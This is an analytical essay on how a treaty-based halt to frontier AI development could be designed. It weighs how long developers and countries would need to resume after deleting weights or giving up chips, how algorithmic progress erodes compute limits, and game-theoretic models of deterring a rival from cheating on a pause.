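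Finke proposes postponing the decision with a five-year treaty. Its limits would apply from the start, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A known end date has a drawback, because developers who expect the treaty to lapse can spend the last year preparing. A large country could also free itself from the treaty without formally withdrawing, by refusing both the conditions and the extension.

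Finke also argues that a withdrawal clause can make a treaty stronger. Governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, so they will be more willing to join if they know they can leave. A government that cannot lawfully leave is also more likely to cheat. Open withdrawal is better for the other members than secret cheating, because they at least learn that the halt is over. Finke would still omit the clause if no country outside the treaty had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

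The first half of this argument is more convincing than the second. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and only North Korea has tried to leave, so an exit clause need not lead to many withdrawals. But the Soviet Union, which could have left the Biological Weapons Convention on three months' notice, stayed in and secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to the programme in 1992. Leaving would have alerted the Soviet Union's rivals, and the convention had no inspectors to catch it if it stayed. An AI treaty with an easy exit but weak inspections would give its members the same choice between leaving openly and cheating in secret.

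## How long would resuming take after several measures together, and does the delay last?

A developer that sold its chips, deleted its weights and dissolved its team would probably need four to six months to return to its old position if it could rent chips, and eight to fourteen if it had to buy them. The delays mostly overlap, so an extra measure often doesn't lengthen the total. The total also shrinks the longer a halt lasts, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute.

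### Combining the measures

Take an illustrative case in which changing the law takes 4 months, replacing the chips 12, rebuilding the research team 6, and training a new model 3. The developer can't train until it has permission, chips and staff, but it can work on getting all three at once. Its resumption time is then the longest of those three delays plus the training time:

max(4, 12, 6) + 3 = 15 months.

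If the law also forbids buying chips or hiring researchers without permission, the legal delay comes first:

4 + max(12, 6) + 3 = 19 months.

Dissolving the team adds nothing to either total, because the new staff would be ready long before the chips. It adds time only if the developer gets chips sooner. If the developer can rent them within a month, the parallel total falls to 9 months, or to 7 if the team has stayed together.

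Dissolving the team therefore helps protect against a quick resumption. Suppose the developer is equally likely to be able to rent within a month or to have to wait the full 12. Dissolving the team raises the average parallel total only from 11 months to 12, but the shortest from 7 to 9. A rival planning for the worst case would care more about the shortest total.

Deleting the weights adds to the total more reliably, because the three months of training can't begin until the chips arrive. A developer that had kept its weights could continue from a checkpoint as soon as it had chips, after 12 months instead of 15.

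These calculations assume that all the chips arrive on the last day. If they arrived at a steady rate over the 12 months, the developer could start training in month 6, when its team was ready, and finish the same amount of computation a little over ten months after deciding to resume. Enlarging a training run partway through is awkward, so a real developer would probably take between ten and fifteen months.

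The next table replaces the invented numbers with the delays estimated earlier for each measure. It leaves out legal barriers.

| What the developer gave up | Longest wait before training | Training and testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights only | None | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 months |
| Weights, chips and team, but it can rent chips and rehire its staff | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 months | 4 to 6 months |
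| The same, but it has to buy chips and hire new researchers | 6 to 11 months | 2 to 3 months | 8 to 14 months |
| The same, and it also gave up its buildings and power connection | 1 to 4 years | 2 to 3 months | 14 to 51 months |

A new team would need six months to a year to produce its first frontier model, including training time. Hiring alone is probably quicker than buying chips, so needing a new team doesn't add to the times in the last two rows.

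Whether a treaty's notice period lengthens these totals depends on what the treaty forbids. If it forbids only training, a departing country can order chips and hire staff during the notice period, so the four months that Finke recommends would add nothing to the third row. If the treaty also limits how many chips a country may own, the country has to wait until the notice period ends before buying chips, and the total becomes 12 to 18 months.

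### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less compute it takes each year to reach the same level of performance. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

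Language models seem to have improved faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then assumed that

capability = *k* × log(compute) + *b*,

where *k* is how much extra compute helps and *b* is the quality of the methods. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because models of the same generation share methods and data. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297 / 0.168), or about six.

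The estimate from Ho and colleagues is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold a year, mostly because *k* is hard to estimate. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly gain and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one, though Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the second figure. They also found that, with training compute held fixed, better methods would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, compared with 0.55 units for the frontier as a whole. On those figures, freezing the size of training runs would remove less than half of the progress.

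A smaller experiment suggests a slower rate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute requirement 12-fold, and better model designs cut it 3.7-fold. If those gains multiply, they come to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the runs used at most 10¹⁹ operations, so the experiment would miss methods that only help in large runs. It also left out reinforcement learning.

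Progress may have sped up in 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on some of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

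That doesn't mean training is getting cheaper seven times faster, since a lower loss can come from more compute as well as from better methods. Radar Digital also notes that indices of overall capability showed no matching jump. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, suggests a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president described the model that began the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but concedes that there was little test data.

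Anthropic's evidence is more direct. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for keeping training below 10²⁶ operations for most of the company's 2026 models. Sixfold a year is a reasonable central guess for the rate of algorithmic progress, but a good plan would also work if the true rate were threefold or twentyfold.

### The example a year later

Suppose the developer in the illustrative case decides to resume after a year in which training methods elsewhere became six times as compute-efficient. It now needs a sixth of the compute to regain its old position, so it can train faster or on fewer chips.

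If it gets all its old chips back, training takes half a month instead of three months, and the parallel total falls only from 15 months to 12.5. The saving is smaller if part of the three months is spent on safety tests, which better training methods don't shorten.

Using fewer chips shortens the delay much more. If the developer needed 100,000 chips before, it can now do the same three-month run on about 17,000. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, so the wait for chips drops from 12 months to 6. The total falls to 9 months if the steps run in parallel, and from 19 months to 13 if permission has to come first.

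The legal delay stays at 4 months, because better algorithms don't make a legislature vote sooner. Rebuilding the team still takes 6 months in this example, although AI agents may shorten that too. Dissolving the team added no delay at first, but it now delays the restart as long as getting the chips does. If the developer can rent 17,000 chips in a month, rebuilding the team is the longest wait.

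The next table shows how much depends on the yearly gain.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time for the old three-month run on 100,000 chips | Chips needed to do it in three months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 100,000 |
| 2.5-fold | 5 weeks | 40,000 |
| 6-fold | 2 weeks | 17,000 |
| 50-fold | 2 days | 2,000 |

Any legal limit on training compute weakens in the same way. At the sixfold yearly rate of progress, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would within a year permit a model that takes 6 × 10²⁶ today. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that since June the company had recommended regulating large developers' models from 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶. He added that the higher threshold, used alone, had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Lowering the threshold tenfold would offset about 15 months of progress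 at the sixfold rate.

backslashN drew a gloomier conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure. Some plans for an international slowdown would let developers publish new training methods, on the theory that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners thought, clusters that nobody watches may already be large enough, or soon will be. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. He guesses that the newest methods cut requirements about threefold, which would still leave a model like Fable 5 needing around 10²⁶ operations, far beyond a small hidden cluster.

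A limit on the model's abilities would not loosen in this way. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on levels of pretraining loss and not pass each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A model that predicts text better than the agreed level would break the limit, even if training methods improve. But measuring loss takes access to the model, whereas outsiders can count chips from shipping records. A loss limit would also miss gains from reinforcement learning, which account for much of the difference between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026).

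### Would a halt slow the research too?

If one company stops, its rivals keep improving their methods, and the company can copy whatever they publish. A worldwide halt would slow algorithmic progress more, but the size of the slowdown depends on whether the halt covers research or only large training runs.

A ban only on large training runs would let most research continue, since OpenAI spent less than a tenth of its 2024 research compute on the final training of models it released. Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that companies held at a pretraining limit could use the time to find better training methods. If gw is right about OpenAI, two years of unused research can produce a sudden jump once a company scales up again, and a long halt might end with a similar jump.

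Cutting the compute available for research would do more. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their compute to make models more capable. In their example, a company starts at 64%, so the cap would cut its research compute by about three-quarters. They roughly estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too short and would use it to set up something more durable.

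Holding training compute fixed may also make new methods less valuable, because some methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In a made-up example from Davidson's (2026) *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, a company's 2026 model uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Matching it with 2025 methods would take 10²⁶, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But when the company tries the new methods at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old methods need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the result, so the gain at fixed scale is 2.5-fold. Davidson thinks the real difference is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. Ho and colleagues assumed that gains are the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

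Stopping progress in methods altogether would require restrictions on people. Barnett and colleagues argue that a halt may have to ban some lines of algorithmic research, because unmonitored chips become more dangerous as methods improve. Governments could track where leading researchers are and whom they work for, monitor their computers, and require developers to instruct their models not to speed up AI research. Barnett and colleagues consider the tracking and the instructions technically ready, but think defining the banned research and monitoring researchers' work still need significant effort.

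Such a ban would be very intrusive and would probably fail to stop some research. A frontier training run needs a data centre, but a researcher can have a useful idea anywhere and test a small version on a few chips. Patel and Han's results also suggest that a ban aimed at model design would miss most of the gains from better data. Collecting and filtering text looks much like ordinary software work, so inspectors would struggle to tell which work was forbidden.

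### A pause defined by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal tries to build this uncertainty into the rules. Borrowing from the 2015 Iran deal, it would define a pause by breakout time instead of a fixed limit on models or compute. The pause would have to be strict enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from what it permits to gravely dangerous AI, such as a system that improves itself without human help or one that enables biological weapons attacks.

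Because each model helps researchers build the next, the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may take less time than the fifth before it. A model that is harmless in itself can therefore still leave too little time to catch someone cheating. The proposal calls for a delay of as much as three years because the estimate could be badly wrong. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, governments could still react, but an estimated one year might turn out to be four months.

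Negotiators could reach the target breakout time by restricting models, chips or both. In the author's example, allowing GPT-6 with some number of chips might give about the same breakout time as allowing only the weaker Fable 5.0 with twice as many. The author's instinct is that governments should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and of version 5.1 of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The pause would also ban efficiency research, though the author expects some to continue and leak. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority in charge would consider destroying the best permitted model and reverting to the previous one. If someone released an open-weight model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips anyone could hold.

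Setting the target as a length of time is better than fixing a number that better methods will make obsolete, but the details are weaker. The author expects full self-improvement within one to two years at the current pace and puts open-weight models six to eight months behind the leaders. Since anyone can start from an open-weight model, destroying every closed one would add at most those six to eight months, for a total of roughly 18 to 32 months. Only the upper part of that range meets the target. Retraining would delay the companies that made the deleted models by just two or three months, unless they also lost their chips. Most of the extra time would have to come from limits on chips and research.

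A limit on chips would also need frequent tightening. If better methods raise efficiency sixfold a year, they cancel a halving of the number of chips in under five months. That rate amounts to a 20% gain about every five weeks, so if the research ban failed, the authority would soon run out of models to destroy in response. It could also respond only to leaks it heard about. Inspectors can't yet prove that every copy of a deleted model is gone, so cutting the number of permitted chips would be easier to verify than deleting another model.

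The safety margin may also be too small. Suppose a forbidden model needs 36 times as much training compute as the permitted one, and a cheating developer with a fixed number of chips waits for better methods to close the gap. If those methods cut the compute needed sixfold a year, the wait is two years. At 2.5-fold it is almost four years, and at fiftyfold about 11 months. The target allows for a threefold error, but Ho and colleagues' range for the rate of progress is wider, and nobody knows how much compute the forbidden capability takes.

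The proposal is also wrong to contrast AI, where progress speeds up, with uranium enrichment, where it assumes every pound takes the same work. Enriching natural uranium to 20% takes about nine-tenths of the work of reaching weapons grade, so the last stretch is quick there too. This is why the Iran deal capped enrichment at 3.67%, well below what a bomb needs. The Iran negotiators' real advantage was that physicists could calculate the breakout time from the size of the stock, its enrichment and the number of centrifuges. Nobody has a comparable formula for AI.

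### Why a dismantled arsenal is harder to rebuild

A country that has given up its enriched uranium faces much the same task whether it changes its mind after one year or twenty. The IAEA has for decades used 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly the amount from which a state could make a bomb. Better designs need somewhat less, but a state still needs a plant to make the material, however much the theory improves.

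Uranium enrichment has become easier, but slowly. The plants the United States built during and after the Second World War pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. Centrifuges do the same work with about a fiftieth of the electricity, but the industry took decades to switch, and the last American plant of the old type didn't close until 2013. At a sixfold saving each year, AI developers would match that fiftyfold saving in a little over two years.

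A developer that learns of a better training method can usually run it on the chips it already has, whereas a country that learns of a better centrifuge still has to make thousands of them from special steel or carbon fibre, and other countries can watch for purchases of those materials. Even if every chip factory closed and 3% of the existing chips failed each year, a sixfold gain in training efficiency over a year would let the remaining chips do almost six times as much useful training. If the factories stayed open, the stock of chips would also grow during the pause.

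Some of the delay from AI measures would last. Treaty notice periods don't get shorter as algorithms improve, and a developer may still have trouble finding experienced staff. But the delay from giving up chips, which is the longest in most of these estimates, depends on how many chips a restart takes.

Regulators could try to keep pace by lowering the limit on training runs every year. A limit that began at 10²⁶ operations and fell sixfold a year would reach 10²⁴ in about two and a half years. Sixteen H100s can perform 10²⁴ operations in two years. If the gains carried over to such small runs, inspectors would have to find clusters that fit in a single room.

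## When does being slow to resume do more harm than good?

A slow restart does the most harm when two rivals have agreed to stop and one of them cheats. If the honest side needs longer to resume than the cheat needs to overtake it, detecting the cheating achieves little, and neither side has much reason to fear being caught. In one worked example, a leading country could safely take about five months to restart when the agreement began, but less than two months a year later. A slow restart also does harm if the halt proves to be a mistake, but governments can plan for that more easily.

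### Catching a cheat in time

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models two countries that have stopped frontier development. The leader is six months ahead, and the follower is tempted to restart in secret.

The follower's catch-up time is how long it would take to pass the point where the leader stopped. It advances through its own research and by copying what the leader already knows. If its own research moves at speed *a*, the gap is *G*, and copying closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap each month, then in the simplest version of the model

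catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*.

Copying the leader helps a follower less as the gap narrows, so the follower closes the last part of the gap slowly. Gan adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped advancing.

The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart. Inspectors have to discover the cheating within that window. If they average *m* discoveries a month, their chance of doing so in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*).

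Gan then assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. A cheat also gets 1.0 if the other side restarts in time. With these payoffs, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches 32%. But inspections cost money, and cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing. At the cost Gan assumes, neither country would pay for more than 0.056 discoveries a month. At that rate, inspectors need 6.89 months to reach a 32% chance, so the agreement fails if the window for catching a cheat is shorter.

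The follower's catch-up time shrinks as the pause goes on, even if both countries comply. Gan assumes that the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more chips. On that assumption, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two.

Gan gives end dates only for restart delays of up to two months. The last two columns of the table show the longest restart delay that would still leave the leader the minimum window at each date, calculated by subtracting that window from each catch-up time.

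| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time | Longest restart the leader can afford | The same, if monitoring costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 5.11 months | 8.55 months |
| 6 | 10.25 | 3.36 | 6.80 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.72 | 5.16 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.21 | 3.65 |
| 24 | 5.74 | None is short enough | 2.29 |

At the higher monitoring cost, even an instant restart is too slow after month 18.9.

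These limits rule out most of the stronger measures if the leader adopts them alone. A leader that had deleted its weights would need two to three months to retrain, and could deter cheating until between month 7 and month 11. If it had also given up its chips and team but could rent chips and rehire staff, it would need four to six months to resume, which would be too slow to deter cheating by month 4 at the latest. If it had to buy chips instead, it would need eight to fourteen months, and the agreement would fail from the first day. A leader that had sealed its chips in their racks at home could have them running again within a month, and could deter cheating until about month 15.

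A short pause avoids much of this problem. If the pause is due to end before a cheating rival could overtake the leader, the leader stays ahead even if inspectors miss the cheating. In Gan's example, the pause would have to be shorter than 12 months, and a leader that needed five months to restart would have to begin restarting by month 7.

### What the numbers depend on

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost as illustrations, and small changes to them shift the dates substantially. Doubling the monitoring cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader could expect 60% rather than 50% of the control after an open race, the follower would have less to lose by cheating, and the last workable date would fall from month 18.9 to month 2.9.

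Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. If growing computing capacity also shortens that time, the agreement could fail after month 12.4. A follower that had scrapped its own chips would be even worse off, because the leader could cheat with little fear of a response.

The harm from a slow restart also depends on what counts as winning. In the example, the follower wins once it passes the point where the leader stopped. That is reasonable if a brief lead is enough to do lasting damage, for instance through cyberattacks. But winning might instead mean being first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's simulation, a leader that paused for three years while the follower cheated from the first day would still build such AI first, in month 39.6, so a few months' delay in restarting would matter much less.

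Even with this kind of deterrence, an attempt to cheat would succeed 68% of the time. To have a 90% chance of catching one in time, a government would need six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times the amount either country would pay for.

The ability to restart quickly is also useless if the leader would not dare to use it. The game assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, but the scenario behind Gan's simulations assumes 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than join the race, and the follower would know it. The threat to restart would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough.

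Carlsmith questions whether governments would want to cheat. A country may believe that rushing ahead alone carries a 50% risk of extinction, and that the risk is 10% if both sides go slowly. It may then prefer to go slowly for as long as its rival does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. Gan assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does, but Gan's example is close to a stag hunt. If the risk from one country's secret programme were 34% instead of the assumed 20%, cheating would be worth no more than cooperating, and nobody would need a quick restart to deter it. Carlsmith adds that a government that thinks the danger is imaginary will rush ahead anyway.

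### Slowing the cheat more than the response

The deterrence objection is strongest when a country disarms alone. Measures that bind both sides also slow a country that cheats, and they strengthen deterrence if they delay the cheating country more than the one responding.

Giving up some chips can pass this test. In Gan's model, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. Because research speed rises with the square root of computing capacity, this would require giving up 44% of its chips. If both countries made that cut, the leader could still restart at once, but its research would be slower.

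Halving the rate at which the follower copies the leader would add 2.9 months. Better protection of training methods could therefore do more than giving up nearly half the chips, without delaying a restart.

Freezing the world's stock of chips would help most in a long agreement. In the model, only growth in computing capacity shortens the time a rival needs to catch up, so if capacity stopped growing, the leader would continue to have at least five months to restart before a rival caught up. In reality, better training methods would still shorten that time, unless the agreement also held back research.

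The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, is a detailed attempt at a mutual agreement. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China that would spread the approach to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox) explains that if the deal broke down, each country could destroy the chips the other had added since it began, partly through off-switches. This is close to ideal for deterrence, because a country that cheated would lose the declared chips it had gained during the pause, while the honest side could restart at once with its older ones. But Plan A would also make developers publish their training methods, which would make cheating easier to spot but speed up copying.

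Scrapping every declared chip looks much worse, because some chips would stay hidden. *Introducing Plan A*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports the project's estimate that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If those chips keep running under inspection, they outnumber the hidden ones by about 66 to 1, and Rodriguez and Cox write that a secret project could not keep up. If governments destroy them, the hidden 1.5% becomes the largest stock in the world. With training methods improving sixfold a year, in about two years and four months that stock could do as much useful training as all existing chips can today. A ban on research would lengthen that time, but the honest countries would have almost nothing to respond with.

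Deleting weights fails the test more clearly, because an honest country would lose two to three months while a cheating country could keep a copy that no inspector can find. Dissolving research teams has a similar drawback, since a small secret team could stay together. A treaty's notice period also delays only those who obey it, so the treaty should let members suspend their obligations as soon as inspectors confirm a serious breach.

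A country could respond to cheating without restarting its own AI development. Carlsmith suggests that countries could deliberately build their permitted data centres where others could attack them if cooperation broke down. A government that had given up its own chips could then still threaten its rival's. This would raise the risk of war, and the threat would work only against sites that government could find.

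### If the halt turns out to be a mistake

Advanced AI might prove less dangerous than people feared, or researchers might solve the main safety problems. Every month spent rebuilding would then delay the benefits for no gain in safety.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence could eventually prevent most of these deaths. If it raised the average remaining lifespan from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97).

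Waiting can still be better than launching at once, because safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's basic model of timing, if the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about seven years when the risk falls by a fifth each year and about four years when it halves each year. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. A pause of months or a few years would do the most good at that point.

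Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today in his argument, though in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he declines to defend that as the correct view overall. Carlsmith calls leaving out future people "a morally glaring omission" and would accept a longer delay.

Bostrom puts the average person's risk of dying at 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, based on 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. If superintelligence would have prevented all those deaths, a restart that took 14 months would raise each living person's chance of dying by about 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. The slow restart would be worth that added risk if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than one to three percentage points, for example by preventing a rash return to full speed. Someone who thinks the present risk of catastrophe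 is 30% might well accept the delay, but someone who thinks it is 1% would reject it.

The harm from a slow restart would often be smaller, because a government could start rebuilding before the safety work was finished. Bostrom's best policy is to launch soon if safety tests go well and wait if they don't. A country could order chips after the first encouraging results and cancel the order if later ones were bad. But someone would have to decide that the results were good enough. Finke considers a council of experts, which might judge whether lifting the limits would make human extinction substantially more likely, but warns that governments may weigh the risks differently from the council and be reluctant to hand it the decision.

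Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Governments might keep postponing a restart indefinitely. Having to rebuild first would make this more likely, because they would have to pay for the chips long before they saw any benefit.

Yet giving up chips reduces another danger on Bostrom's list, an explosive jump in AI when the pause ends. A developer that has to buy its chips back in stages can't return to full speed right away, which gives safety researchers more time to notice problems.

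### Do easily reversed halts last?

People who want a slow restart doubt that a halt can last if it is easy to end. Events in 2026 support them. OpenAI and Anthropic restarted most of their paused training within weeks, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A national halt would face greater pressure to resume. According to Axios, roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to hopes for AI, so a president who could restart development with a signature would hear constant demands to do so. Carlsmith expects halts lasting decades to be hard to sustain, partly because a new government may abandon its predecessor's commitments.

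Nuclear testing provides evidence on both sides. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without a treaty or inspectors. The halt was easy to reverse and lasted less than three years. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union, which had prepared in secret, announced that it would resume. It exploded a bomb the next day and carried out dozens of tests that autumn. The United States resumed underground tests within two weeks of the first Soviet explosion but took until April 1962 to begin a major series in the atmosphere.

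In 1963 the same three countries signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. To win Senate support, President Kennedy promised to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The United States maintained some of that readiness for decades, and none of the three has tested in the atmosphere since. This suggests that a halt can last even if its members could end it quickly. It helped that other countries could detect an atmospheric test from far away, and that all three could go on testing underground. A ban on frontier AI would have similar advantages only if inspections were good and developers could still do profitable work.

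A halt could also be designed so that a company can't easily end it for commercial reasons, but it can end quickly if a rival cheats. The company's chips could sit in sealed racks, and a regulator could release them only after inspectors had confirmed a rival's breach or the developer had passed agreed safety tests. Managers could not resume under pressure from investors, but the country could still respond to a breach within weeks. Like other forms of domestic custody, this would restrain the company but not its government.

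### One company, one country or two

Deterrence hardly matters for a single company, because its competitors have usually promised nothing in return. Axios reports that employees of several leading companies wrote in the *Pacing the Frontier* letter that no developer could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". If one did, its rivals could rent its chips and hire its staff.

Carlsmith distinguishes "burning a lead", where a developer slows down but stays ahead, from "dropping out of the race". Bostrom finds burning a lead relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But it only works if the developer can restart quickly. A company that is two months ahead and needs four to six months to resume has dropped out, even if it meant only to burn its lead. Dropping out may still be the right choice for a company that refuses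 to take part in work it considers too dangerous, or that wants to spend its resources on safety research for everyone. A slow restart would make that decision harder to reverse, but would do little to slow the industry.

A leading country has more time. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, close to the six months in Gan's example, where a leader that paused alone would have 12 months before its rival overtook it. If rebuilding took four to six months, the country would have to decide to resume by month 6 to 8 of the pause to avoid being overtaken. If it took eight to fourteen months, the country would have to start rebuilding by month 4 at the latest, and it might already be too late when the pause began.

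A mutual agreement is valuable mainly because it can last longer. In Gan's simulations, a race between the two countries ends in catastrophe 80% of the time. A 12-month pause by the leader alone cuts this to 29%, and a 12-month pause by both cuts it only slightly further, to 27%. Extending the mutual pause to two years lowers the risk to 7%, and extending it to three lowers it to 2.3%. These figures assume that the first country to finish developing its AI ends the danger from the other's. If each programme stays dangerous until it is complete, the two-year pause still leaves a 79% risk.

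Plan A would pause for five years, from 2035 to 2040, far beyond Gan's date of month 18.9. Matching the follower's safety research to the leader's would make cooperation more valuable and move that date to month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring would delay it further, but if the trend in Gan's figures held, the date would still come after about three years unless the agreement also limited growth in computing capacity.

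Closely matched rivals can tolerate the least delay in restarting. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing capacity as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. No agreement could then begin at the original monitoring cost, and at half that cost one could begin only if the leader were able to restart in less than a month. For countries that are nearly level, Bostrom suggests that both suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle. Both would keep their chips and could restart almost at once.
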